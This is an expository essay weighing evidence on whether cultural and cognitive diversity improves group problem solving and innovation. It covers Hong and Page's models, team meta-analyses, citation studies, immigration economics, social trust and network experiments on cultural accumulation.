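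To model smoother problems, Grim and colleagues gave random heights to only some of the points and joined them with straight lines. The smoothing factor is the average distance between those points. The random teams' advantage shrank as the rings became smoother, and beyond a factor of 4 the best individuals won by a small margin. At a factor of 6, for example, the best individuals averaged about 76.0 and the random teams about 75.6.

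On these smoother rings the best solvers were real experts, because doing well on one ring predicted doing well on another. Nearly all of them had the steps 1 and 12. A step of 1 climbs a slope without overshooting the top, and a step of 12 can jump across a valley to the next slope. Since these steps were useful nearly everywhere, a team didn't lose much when all its members had them.

Random teams did better again when there were more methods to choose from. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best individuals won when the longest possible step was 12, but the random teams won when it was 24. As a rough rule, random teams did better when the longest step was at least three times the smoothing factor. With more steps available, the ones experts favour make up a smaller share of the total, and the members of a random team are less likely to duplicate each other.

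How a team works together also matters. In what Grim and colleagues call a tournament, all members search from the same point at once, then move to the highest point any of them found. This is more like a meeting in which people call out suggestions, and it favours the random teams, as does increasing the team size. Landemore and Sakai describe related work from 2018 in which mixed teams of nine did best on smoother problems. The ideal team had only one or two randomly chosen members in a relay, but about five or six in a tournament.

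In these experiments, both kinds of team communicate perfectly, but people who think differently may misunderstand each other more often. In *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023), Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer added errors to the teams' messages. According to Landemore and Sakai's summary, diverse teams still won on the least predictable problems, but lost on all the others when working in a relay.

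Treating any of these thresholds as advice would be a mistake, because nobody has measured the smoothing factor of designing a vaccine or reforming a pension system, and nobody knows how many "steps" an engineer has. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models provide no reliable evidence of when it does. This seems right. The simulations show that diverse groups can do better or worse than high-ability ones, and which features of a problem affect the result, but finding out how often each happens would require studying real teams.

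### Guessing a number

Groups also make estimates, such as how much a bridge will cost or how many people will catch the flu. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies found diversity mattered more than ability in such tasks, while ability tended to matter more for hard technical problems. Page uses a second result, the diversity prediction theorem, to explain why diversity helps with estimates.

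Suppose *n* people guess a number whose true value is *θ*. Person *i* guesses *sᵢ*, and the group's guess is the average, *c*. Each person's error can be split into two parts:

$$s_i - \theta = (s_i - c) + (c - \theta)$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(s_i - \theta)^2 = (s_i - c)^2 + 2(s_i - c)(c - \theta) + (c - \theta)^2$$

Now take the average over everyone in the group. The middle term disappears, because the guesses above the average exactly balance the guesses below it. Rearranging what is left gives

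$$(c - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - c)^2$$

In words, the group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses.

Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 6, 9 and 18. Their errors are −4, −1 and 8, so the average squared error is (16 + 1 + 64)/3 = 27. The average guess is 11, and the guesses differ from it by −5, −2 and 7, so the variance is (25 + 4 + 49)/3 = 26. The squared error of the average guess is 27 − 26 = 1, which matches (11 − 10)² = 1.

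The variance can't be negative, so the group's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The group can still do worse than its best member. Here it only ties with the person who guessed 9.

Adding variance doesn't necessarily reduce a group's error, because changing anyone's guess usually changes the average squared error too. If the person who guessed 18 guesses 24 instead, the variance rises from 26 to 62, but the average squared error rises from 27 to 71. The group's guess becomes 13, and its squared error rises from 1 to 9. Romaniega points out that Page overlooked this in a lecture, when he said that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small, but got it right in a later book, where he warns against simply picking the most diverse group.

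Landemore has claimed that an extra unit of diversity reduces a group's error as much as an extra unit of ability does. Romaniega calls this entirely wrong, which is a little harsh, because the claim is true if the average individual error stays the same. If the truth is 10 and two people both guess 12, the group's average is off by 2. If one of them guesses 8 instead, she is no more accurate, but the two mistakes cancel and the average is exactly right. But nothing guarantees that new members will be wrong in the opposite direction, and those who are merely further from the truth may make the group less accurate.

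### Should everyone have a say?

Hélène Landemore makes the most ambitious use of these results in her argument for democracy. Politics is unpredictable, so nobody can know which skills or viewpoints a country will need. Landemore argues that cognitive diversity matters more than individual ability in these conditions, and that the simplest way to get it is to include everyone. She calls this "numbers trump ability". When a decision can't include everyone, she recommends choosing representatives by lottery.

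Romaniega objects that the theorem assumes a great deal of ability, since its solvers never make a solution worse. He proves a rival theorem in which one team never makes a solution worse, while the other is more diverse but has one member who makes one solution worse. He also assumes that a team stops if its members start undoing each other's changes. The first team then always reaches the best solution and the second sometimes doesn't, so ability trumps diversity. Romaniega doesn't think his theorem shows anything about society either. He wants to show, and does, that a small change in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

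Landemore answers worries about ability by arguing that discussion weeds out bad ideas, so an uninformed participant does no harm beyond taking up time. The process works like a tournament, in which only the best suggestion survives each round. But this depends on people recognising the best suggestion when they hear it and wanting the same thing. Voters who disagree about whether a tax should be fair or efficient may never agree on which proposal is better.

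Landemore and Sakai (2024) defend a more modest view. They searched 2,662 publications for simulations that repeat or adapt Hong and Page's model, and found that diverse teams regularly won on the least predictable problems, although this did not hold in one related model. The best individuals usually won on the most predictable problems. Landemore and Sakai therefore suggest that ordinary citizens should decide unpredictable issues, experts should decide predictable ones, and a mixture of the two should decide those in between.

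They estimate how predictable each policy area is with an index of how often newspapers mention uncertainty in connection with it. By this measure, health care is the least predictable area and monetary policy the most. This is a weak point in the argument, because newspapers may write about uncertainty when an election is close or a bill has stalled. In the model, a problem is unpredictable if similar solutions have unrelated results, and health policy may not fit that definition. For example, raising the price of a prescription by 10 cents will probably have much the same effect as raising it by 11.

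The model supports including enough people more than it supports including everyone. Once a team has all the useful methods, further members add nothing. In Hong and Page's results, doubling a random team from ten to twenty raised its average only from 94.53 to 94.72. Political problems surely call for more than twelve methods, so the number of people needed may be much larger, but the gains should level off in the same way. An assembly of a few hundred citizens chosen by lottery might find solutions almost as good as the whole electorate's. Other reasons to give everyone a vote, such as equal respect, don't depend on who is better at solving problems.

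Hong and Page's argument withstands the criticism best on the question of whom to add to a team. If a company already employs several people like Ada, it may gain more from Ben than from another Ada, even though Ben did worse on the test. Employers who rank applicants by a single score and hire from the top can miss this. But Ben must be good at something the others can't do, and they must be able to see that his contribution is an improvement.

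Ben doesn't have to come from another culture for the model to apply, and groups can differ in identity without differing much in outlook, as in Northern Ireland. Hong and Page also warn that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust.

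## Does cultural variety produce more innovation in practice?

The solvers in Hong and Page's model differ in how they search for answers. Researchers can't easily observe this in real people, so most studies of teams, companies and countries record nationality, ethnicity or place of birth instead. These are a good substitute only if people from different groups think differently, and often they don't.

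*Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) compared people's answers to surveys of values in 76 countries. Someone's ethnic group helped a little to predict their answers, but answers varied much more within groups than between them. A country with many ethnic groups therefore needn't have a wide variety of values, and the paper concluded that ethnic and cultural diversity are unrelated.

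Values aren't the same as ways of solving problems, though. Two engineers may disagree about religion and still test a bridge in the same way. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* (Mejia, Elsamani and Kajikawa, 2026) cites research that links cultural background to differences in perception and reasoning, so a person's origin probably gives some clue to how they think, but it is a weak one. A study that measures diversity by nationality or surname may therefore miss a real benefit of different viewpoints, or find a benefit that has nothing to do with them.

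### Teams at work

The largest recent summary of research on teams is *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (2024), a meta-analysis by Wallrich, Opara and colleagues. They searched in 13 languages and pooled 2,638 results from 615 reports. They registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick an analysis for the answer it gives.

They measured the link between diversity and performance as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. For demographic diversity, which includes age, gender, ethnicity and nationality, the average correlation was 0.014. To see how small this is, suppose we divide teams into a more diverse half and a less diverse half. If both diversity and performance follow a bell curve, the chance that a team from the more diverse half performs better than the median team is

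$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For a correlation of 0.014, this is 50.4%, hardly better than a coin toss. Differences in nationality had a tiny positive correlation with performance, and differences in race or ethnicity had no reliable correlation with it.

For creativity or innovation, the average correlation across all kinds of diversity was 0.056, which raises the chance to 51.8%. But this larger figure came mainly from differences in education and jobs, not from demographic diversity. This fits the model quite well, since a chemist and an accountant probably differ more in their methods than two chemists from different countries.

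Most of these results are correlations in existing teams, so they can't show what would happen if a manager changed a team's membership. Successful teams may find it easier to recruit abroad, for example. Wallrich and colleagues also found signs that researchers were less likely to publish significant negative results about demographic diversity than positive ones, so even 0.014 may be too high. They estimate that 80% of the true correlations for demographic diversity lie between roughly −0.2 and 0.2, so diversity probably goes with noticeably better work in some teams and noticeably worse work in others.

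Only 9% of their results on demographic diversity concerned race or ethnicity, while gender and age made up almost three quarters. *Unraveling the effects of cultural diversity in teams* (Stahl, Maznevski and colleagues, 2009), an older meta-analysis, focuses more on culture. It combined 108 studies of teams whose members differed in nationality, ethnicity or cultural values. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the averages from this meta-analysis.

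| Outcome | Teams | Average correlation with cultural diversity | Chance that a more diverse team is above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 160 | 0.16 | 55% |
| Satisfaction with the team | 425 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Conflict about the task | 629 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Effective communication | 300 | −0.03 | 49% |
| Social integration (cohesion, trust and morale) | 1,382 | −0.07 | 48% |
| Performance | 7,184 | −0.02 | 49% |

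The correlations for communication and performance are too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation for creativity is the largest in the table but has the least evidence behind it, only five studies. Stahl and colleagues calculated that three more studies with null results would have made it statistically insignificant. The tasks included brainstorming and writing endings for short stories, which are quite different from designing an engine.

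Stahl and colleagues suggest that diverse teams gain ideas but lose time and goodwill, and that these effects on performance roughly cancel out. This is plausible, although the average effect on performance would also be near zero if diversity made little difference to anything. Later research supports the idea that diverse teams have more friction. Wallrich and colleagues report a 2021 meta-analysis by Triana and others in which diversity of personality, values and culture correlated at 0.14 with conflict and −0.13 with good teamwork. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that people in demographically diverse teams were more inclined to sort each other into social categories, which can divide colleagues into "us" and "them".

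More time together does not seem to solve this. In the studies that Stahl and colleagues combined, cultural diversity went with more conflict in teams that had spent over 20 hours together than in newer ones. They suggest that teams with more time may take on harder tasks and get into deeper disagreements. Cultural diversity also went with worse communication in large teams (a correlation of −0.27), but not in small ones.

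None of this shows whether the creative benefit comes from the mixture of nationalities or from differences in what people think. *Team creativity/innovation in culturally diverse teams* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) separates surface-level diversity, meaning visible or recorded differences such as nationality and ethnicity, from deep-level diversity, meaning differences in values and attitudes. Surface-level diversity had no overall relation to creativity, and on simple tasks the relation was negative. Deep-level diversity was positively related to creativity, at least when members worked in the same place and depended on each other's work.

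We would expect this if innovation benefits from differences in how people think but not from differences in nationality. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Wallrich and colleagues found no reliable correlation between diversity of values and performance in general. But a manager who wants new ideas would do better to ask candidates how they would approach a problem than where their parents came from.

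### Who writes the most cited papers?

Science is easier to study than most kinds of work, because papers list their authors and cite each other. The best-known result comes from *The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration* (AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon, 2018). The study analysed over nine million papers by six million scientists and measured diversity of ethnicity, discipline, gender, university and length of career. Ethnic diversity correlated most strongly with citations. A machine-learning program inferred the scientists' ethnicity from their names, according to Physics World's *Ethnic diversity boosts scientific impact* (2018).

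To get closer to measuring a causal effect, AlShebli and colleagues compared roughly the tenth of papers with the most ethnically diverse authors to the tenth with the least. They matched papers by year, field, number of authors, the authors' earlier citations and the ranking of their universities. The more diverse papers received 10.63% more citations in their first five years. The gap was only 3.37% when they compared the more diverse half of all papers with the less diverse half. They then made the same comparison for individual scientists, using the ethnic diversity of all their collaborators, and the gap between the top and bottom groups was 47.67%.

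The second figure is much less trustworthy than the first, because the researchers didn't match scientists by their earlier success. A biologist who makes an important discovery will get invitations from laboratories all over the world, so her fame will bring her diverse collaborators.

AlShebli and colleagues also shuffled ethnicities at random among researchers whose papers had the same field, year and team size, and the gap in citations almost disappeared. They take this to suggest that ethnic diversity caused the gap. The test does rule out field, year and team size as explanations. But the gap would also have disappeared if the real reason for it were that famous universities attract both citations and people from many countries, because the shuffle would have broken that link too.

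Another problem is that citations measure attention, and a mixed team may get more of it without having better ideas. If one author works in Nairobi and another in Toronto, colleagues in both cities will hear about the paper. Mejia and colleagues tried to separate where authors work from where they or their families came from. For 139,560 recent papers in six areas, including space, management and quantum research, they had a language model infer each author's region of origin from the name. They compared how often different kinds of team produced a paper in the most cited tenth of its field.

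The baseline was a team at a single institution whose authors shared one region of origin. Single-institution teams with several origins scored between 0.90 and 1.39 times the baseline, depending on the field, and were reliably ahead in only two of the six fields. International teams with one shared origin, such as Chinese authors in Beijing and London, scored between 1.43 and 2.01 times the baseline. Teams that were both international and mixed did best, at 1.65 to 2.77 times the baseline. Some of that advantage came from their larger size. In quantum research, for example, comparing teams of equal size reduced their score from 1.92 to 1.38 times the baseline.

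Working in several countries seems to matter more for citations than coming from several regions. Mejia and colleagues think the most likely reason is that international work reaches a wider audience, and they mention earlier research that found international teams combined ideas in less novel ways than other teams. They call their study descriptive, since they didn't adjust for funding, seniority or the prestige of institutions. If they are right about the audience, citations are poor evidence that mixed teams are more inventive.

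Both studies measure ancestry at most. A program that reads names can't distinguish a student who grew up in Seoul from one whose grandparents left Korea for Los Angeles, although perhaps only the first learned to think about science outside America.

### New ideas that nobody uses

Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, measured novelty by new links between concepts rather than by citations. They searched about 1.2 million doctoral theses, written at American universities between 1977 and 2015, for pairs of concepts that no earlier thesis in the collection had linked. One thesis was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys", which the researchers consider innovative because scientists often trace the virus to nonhuman primates. The median thesis introduced four new links, and about half of all new links never appeared in a later thesis.

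Women and nonwhite students introduced more new links than men and white students in the same discipline, university and year. Students also introduced more if few others in their discipline shared their race or gender. However, later authors used the new links of women and nonwhite students less often. The researchers call this a paradox because scientists seem to neglect the people who innovate most. They also found that students from underrepresented racial groups had 25% lower odds of becoming research professors, even when their theses were as novel and influential as those of other students.

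Part of the reason, at least for women, may be that they connected ideas from more distant fields, and scientists use such links less often whoever makes them. In an article by Blei, Hofstra offers another explanation, that the majority has more say over what counts as a useful innovation. *Diverse Identities Are Irrelevant to Science*, a National Association of Scholars opinion piece critical of diversity policies, argues that the study may show the opposite of what its authors believe. That reading is possible because anyone can link two concepts that don't belong together, and other scientists may be right to ignore the result.

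We can't settle this with the thesis data, because the number of later uses depends both on how good an idea is and on whether people listen to the person who had it. The results about careers are harder for the critics to explain, because the researchers compared people whose ideas others had used equally often. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026) describes a similar pattern in published papers, where teams with more women gained less journal prestige from surprising combinations of ideas. That result is about gender, and Hofstra's is about gender and race as inferred from names, so neither shows whether someone brought up in a different culture has more new ideas.

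If there is a discount, though, it matters for any kind of variety, because the benefit in Hong and Page's model depends on everyone recognising an improvement as soon as a teammate finds it. A university that admits people with unusual ideas but ignores those ideas will invent no more than before.

### Diverse executives and higher profits

The most widely quoted figures about diversity in business come from McKinsey, a consulting firm. In its 2020 report, companies in the top quarter for the ethnic and cultural diversity of their executives were 36% more likely to have above-average profits than those in the bottom quarter.

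Green and Hand (2024), two accounting researchers, tried to reproduce these results in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*. McKinsey had chosen its own set of companies, so they used the S&P 500, a public list of large American firms, and copied McKinsey's measure of diversity. They found no significant relation between the racial and ethnic diversity of executives and any of six measures of success, including profit margins, sales growth and return to shareholders.

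They also noticed that McKinsey compared the diversity of a company's executives with its profits from earlier years. A company's present managers can't have caused its past profits, so if the relation is real, it may mean that profitable companies find it easier to hire a varied group of executives.

This failure to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none. With 500 firms, a correlation must be about 0.09 to be statistically significant, and Wallrich and colleagues put the average correlation between all kinds of team diversity and company finances at only 0.011. Green and Hand would almost certainly have missed an effect that small. But such an effect would also matter little to shareholders, and it is far smaller than the one McKinsey advertised.

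Another popular claim is that diverse teams make better decisions 87% of the time. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* points out that the original study by Cloverpop compared diverse teams with individuals working alone. The result might show only that several people decide better than one.

### The chemists who left Germany

The effects of diversity are hard to isolate when people choose their own colleagues, so economists look for events that moved people for other reasons. In April 1933, for example, a new Nazi law removed Jewish scholars from German universities. Many of the chemists among them eventually went to the United States.

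Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared American patents in the émigré chemists' fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. This comparison could mislead if the émigrés who reached America worked in fields that were about to grow there, or had to settle for neglected ones. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which the chemists had chosen before anyone knew they would have to leave. They again found a substantial increase.

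This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the team studies, but it isn't clearly evidence about culture. The émigrés knew chemistry that few Americans knew, and Norwegians with the same training might have done as much for American industry. The increase also came mostly from new researchers entering the émigrés' fields, not from existing inventors becoming more productive. In Hong and Page's example, this would be like Ben training and attracting more people like himself rather than helping Ada when she was stuck.

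German chemists could bring something new because they had developed their methods in their own universities, with their own teachers and problems. So the example gives some support to the case for variety between countries, whether or not we call a tradition of research a culture. It doesn't show that the world had more inventions because they moved, since the same chemists would have gone on working in Germany if the Nazis had left them alone.

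Immigrants who bring knowledge from a separate tradition don't always increase what the host country produces, and they can displace people who already work there. Soviet mathematicians worked for decades with little contact with the West and developed their own specialities. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of them emigrated. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) found that American mathematicians in the fields where the newcomers were strongest began to publish less. University posts and journal pages were limited, and the newcomers took some of them. The paper found no sign that the total output of mathematics had grown much, though the newcomers may still have improved its quality.

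### Where a country's immigrants come from

*Birthplace Diversity and Economic Prosperity* (Alesina, Harnoss and Rapoport, 2016) studied whole countries and measured diversity by the chance that two people picked at random were born in different countries, which is one minus the sum of squares used earlier for languages. But this number mostly reflects how many immigrants a country has. Suppose 10% of the population are immigrants. If they all come from one country, the chance is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²), or 18%. If they come in equal numbers from ten countries, it rises only to 1 − (0.9² + 10 × 0.01²), or 18.9%, even though the immigrants are far more varied.

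The economists therefore measured the variety among immigrants separately from their share of the population. Variety here is the chance that two immigrants were born in different countries, which in the example is zero in the first case and 90% in the second. In data for 195 countries in 1990 and 2000, they found that greater variety went with higher income per person, especially if the immigrants were skilled and the country was already fairly rich. They estimated that raising the variety of skilled immigrants by one percentage point increased income by about 2% in the long run.

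Prosperous countries attract people from everywhere, so their variety may be a result of their wealth rather than a cause of it. The economists therefore predicted each country's immigration from factors such as its distance from other countries and whether they shared a border or a language, and used only the predicted variety. It was still associated with higher income. But a country's location also affects its trade, which can make it rich without any help from immigrants, so the method only reduces the problem. Higher income also doesn't necessarily mean more innovation, since a country may become richer because immigrants fill jobs that nobody else has the skills to do.

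Birthplace is still a better guide to culture than a surname if, as Alan Patten argues, people share a culture when the same institutions formed them. Someone who went to school in Brazil has usually been formed by different institutions from someone who went to school in Poland. The benefit was also greatest when immigrants came from countries moderately different from their new home. This would make sense if people from similar countries have little to add and people from very different ones find it harder to work with the locals.

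But the study gives little support to preserving many cultures within one country over generations. It measures diversity by birthplace, so the children of immigrants count as natives, and a country with several old ethnic groups but no immigrants scores zero. The economists found that diversity of birthplace was almost unrelated to ethnic and linguistic diversity. AlShebli and colleagues cite research finding that ethnic polarisation, where a society divides into a few large groups, harms economic development.

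### Trust between neighbours

The friction that researchers find in teams may also affect whole neighbourhoods. In *E Pluribus Unum* (2007), the political scientist Robert Putnam reported on a survey of about 30,000 people in 41 American communities. People in neighbourhoods with a more even mixture of white, black, Hispanic and Asian residents trusted their neighbours less, trusted even people of their own race less, and had fewer friends. Putnam described them as hunkering down. He also thought that immigration brought important benefits and that, in the long run, successful societies overcome the problem by forming new, broader identities.

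In *Love Thy Neighbor?*, Abascal and Baldassarri (2015) reanalysed the survey and came to a different conclusion. Black and Hispanic Americans report less trust than white Americans wherever they live, perhaps with good reason, and mixed neighbourhoods have more Black and Hispanic residents. These neighbourhoods also tend to be poorer, and people move in and out more often. Once they took all this into account, diversity itself explained very little of the difference in trust. The remaining link was specific to white people, who reported less trust when they had more neighbours of other races.

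Research in other countries suggests that the problem is real but small. Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov (2020), in *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust*, combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies and found a negative relation between diversity and trust, with an average correlation of about −0.03 after adjusting for other factors. The relation was stronger for trust in neighbours than for trust in people generally, and stronger when researchers measured diversity close to people's homes. Most of the studies compare different places at one time, so the relation may partly reflect who chooses to live where. Trusting people might seek out mixed areas, for example, which would make the effect look smaller than it is, or they might be better able to afford to leave, which would make it look larger.

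By the formula used for teams, a correlation of −0.03 means that 49% of people in the more diverse half of places are more trusting than the median person. This effect is about as small as the benefits for team performance. It is therefore inconsistent to treat the loss of trust as proof that diversity is destroying communities while dismissing the gain in innovation, or to cite the gain while ignoring the loss.

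Nearly all of these studies measure diversity by counting ethnic groups, so they can't show whether neighbours become wary because others live differently or merely because they look different. In Desmet and colleagues' survey of 76 countries, civil conflict was more likely where ethnic groups also differed in their values, which is some evidence that differences in how people live matter. If so, ethnic variety is most dangerous where it is most likely to bring different viewpoints.

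## How much contact between cultures makes the best use of their differences?

If mixed neighbourhoods make people a little warier of each other, different groups could keep apart, but then they couldn't learn from each other or combine their ideas. When cultures do meet, though, they tend to become more alike, which leaves fewer differences to learn from.

In *On Liberty*, Mill asks why Europe kept improving while other civilisations, as he saw it, stood still. The Adam Smith Institute's *JS Mill on Europe* reprints his answer, that Europe is "wholly indebted to this plurality of paths" of character and culture. He adds that Europe is losing this advantage as it moves towards a "Chinese ideal of making all people alike". The contrast with China is poor evidence, since the Chinese invented paper, printing and gunpowder. But Mill also explains that variety helped because people on different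 paths, who usually wanted to force everyone else onto their own, rarely succeeded for long, and in time each group accepted what the others had to offer. Europeans could therefore learn from each other while remaining separate enough to develop differently.

Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill praised the blending of nationalities. He thought a Breton gained far more by joining fully in French life than by staying to "sulk on his own rocks", and he thought the same of the Welsh and the Scottish Highlanders in Britain. He tried to hold both views by arguing that blending doesn't destroy the original types, because enough examples of each will remain. In his view, it softens their extremes and fills the gaps between them, so the mixed nation inherits the strengths of both.

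The two views are consistent if Mill wanted mixture within nations and variety between them, since Bretons can become French while the French remain unlike the Germans. But he had little reason to be sure that enough variety between nations would remain. In *On Liberty*, he takes from Wilhelm von Humboldt the idea that people need "freedom, and a variety of situations" to develop, and he complains that trade, schooling and better transport are putting everyone in the same situation. These changes would presumably also make the French more like the Germans.

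### Learning from each other without losing anything

Contact can make cultures more alike without wasting their differences. Suppose the people in each of two valleys know ten recipes that the people in the other don't. If they teach each other all of them, everyone knows the same twenty recipes. Something is lost only if people give up some of the old recipes, or if they would have kept inventing different ones had they stayed apart.

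Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, emphasise the gains from contact. They argue that inventions come less from lone geniuses than from a "collective brain", a population whose members copy each other, make lucky mistakes and combine what they have learned from different people. At least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace each thought of natural selection after reading Malthus and travelling among islands. On this account, people invent more if they belong to a larger and better connected population, copy more accurately and vary more in what they do. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite research on Pacific islands, where larger populations with more contact with other islands had more tools and more complex ones. This fits the theory, but better tools could also increase contact, since people with better boats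 can visit their neighbours more easily.

The differences that people could combine also make it harder for them to work together. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, call this the paradox of diversity and illustrate it with a model of specialisation. Suppose there are four fields and each person has time to gain 12 units of skill. If everyone studies all four, they reach only 3 units in each, but any two people can discuss any of them. If everyone studies one field, they reach 12 units, but people in different fields share no knowledge. If each person studies two, they reach 6 units in each, and someone who knows both medicine and engineering can explain doctors' ideas to engineers.

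Much of this applies better to professions than to ethnic cultures, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also cite an experiment on something closer to a culture. Small groups in a laboratory each developed their own shorthand for a shared task. When the experimenters merged the groups, they performed worse because their members used different shorthand.

### Three pairs of students

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested how much contact is best by having 144 students in Montpellier play a computer game. Each player had 72 attempts to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Players started with six ingredients. Two of the 56 possible mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient, which began a separate line of discoveries, A or B. After three discoveries on one line, a player could go further only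 by combining the third ingredient from line A with the third from line B.

The students played in groups of six. In half of the groups, every player saw the other five players' work after each attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's work. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own.

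| | Fully connected groups (12) | Partly connected groups (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third discovery on line A | 6 | 11 |
| Reached the third discovery on line B | 4 | 8 |
| Reached both | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that reached both went on to combine them. The fully connected groups scored higher early on, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 attempts. When one player made a useful discovery on line A, the others quickly copied it, and the first steps on line B then looked like a waste of time. In the partly connected groups, a pair could work on line B without knowing that another pair was already doing better on line A.

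Three of the five partly connected groups that failed to reach both did so because all three pairs had happened to follow the same line. That is about what we would expect by luck. If each pair is equally likely to follow either line, the chance that all three follow the same one is 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four, so separation doesn't guarantee variety. In the other two groups, the pairs had started on different lines, but even a brief visit was enough for everyone to switch to whichever line was ahead.

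The game favours separation in some ways. Derex and Boyd designed it so that the best remedies required both lines. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, players searched a map and could jump to any point on it, and better connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd reply that technology is more like their game, because people can't invent some things until they have invented others. This seems right about their example, the bench vice, which combines a screw with a lever, but many improvements don't require combining two long, separate lines of invention.

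### Giving up too soon

Scientists can also abandon a good idea because they know too much about each other's early results. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrated this with the history of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but in the 1950s a large study failed to find the bacteria, and most researchers turned to stomach acid instead. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren finally showed that bacteria caused most ulcers.

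In Zollman's models, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which works better. Each uses the method that seems better, then revises that opinion based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop the better method, and then nobody produces the results that would change their minds. With fewer connections, some scientists don't see the unlucky results and keep testing the better method. The group takes longer to agree, but is more likely to agree on the better method.

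Stubborn scientists can have the same effect, since they keep testing a method after others lose faith in it. But if scientists are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may go on disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter. Zollman therefore recommends temporary diversity. This suits medicine, where a disease may have one main cause, but it gives no reason to want permanent disagreement. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that fewer connections help only in a limited range of cases, mainly when there are few scientists and the two methods are hard to tell apart.

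### Mixing methods, separating solutions

A culture includes both methods for solving problems and solutions already found, and contact may affect the two differently. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) simulated 100 problem solvers in a ring, each in touch with four neighbours. In each round, a solver copied her most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better than she was, and otherwise tried a small change to her own solution.

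In one experiment, half the solvers used one search method and half used another. Gomez and Lazer call this a difference of "ability", though neither half was more skilled. When the two kinds lived in separate blocks of 50, their average final score was 0.47, where 1 is the best possible. When they alternated around the ring, it was 0.95. As with Ada and Ben in the earlier example, a stuck solver could often rely on a neighbour with a different method to find the next step.

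In another experiment, all the solvers used the same method but began from five different solutions. Mixing the starting solutions helped at first, but the solvers did best in the long run when those who shared a starting solution were grouped in five blocks of 20. In the mixed rings, all the solvers soon copied whichever solution looked best, while those in separate blocks kept improving solutions that looked poor at first but sometimes led to better ones.

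A farmer who moves abroad brings both her way of thinking and what she knows about irrigation, so it would be hard for people from different cultures to live together but keep their solutions to themselves. The solvers in the model can copy a neighbour's solution but never her method, so both methods remain however long they live side by side. Real people learn methods from their neighbours too, and their children may all learn the same ones at school. The result in favour of mixing therefore applies best to differences that last despite contact.

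*Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan, 2024) models differences that contact does not erase. In its simulation of 1,000 people, the same solution is more useful to people with some skills than to people with others, as a fishing net is more useful on the coast than in the mountains. On simple problems, this diversity always slowed people down. On complex problems, diverse populations did worse than uniform ones when people had 4 contacts on average, but better when they had 40.

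This weakens the case for separation. People with the same skills tend to copy the same mediocre solution, and more contact makes this worse. But people with different skills benefit from more contact because they can help each other when they get stuck. These results concern the average person's success, however. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at the best result anyone achieved, the number of contacts mattered much less. For an invention that everyone can later use, the best result may be what matters.

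### Too isolated to remember

The pairs of students in Montpellier never forgot a discovery, because the computer kept a record. People who rely on memory and teaching can lose what they know. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2021) describes a BaYaka population in Congo whose members used 32 medicinal plants, although no single person knew all of them. If such a population broke up into a few isolated families, each would keep only part of the knowledge and might lose more whenever an old person died. *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) gives the well-known example of Tasmania, where researchers think people lost complex tools when population changes made it harder to pass on the skills.

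Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, ran a simulation that included this kind of loss and found that populations accumulated the most complex culture at an intermediate level of separation. Fully connected populations could maintain complex skills but had too little variety to improve them much further. Very fragmented populations couldn't maintain complex skills, despite having plenty of variety.

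The board game Go shows a similar pattern in real life. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) reports that, after the Second World War, players used the widest variety of openings when they belonged to many small communities. The variety declined as international play and the internet brought them into fewer, larger groups. Players may have dropped some openings because they had learned that those openings lose, so the decline doesn't show that Go got worse.

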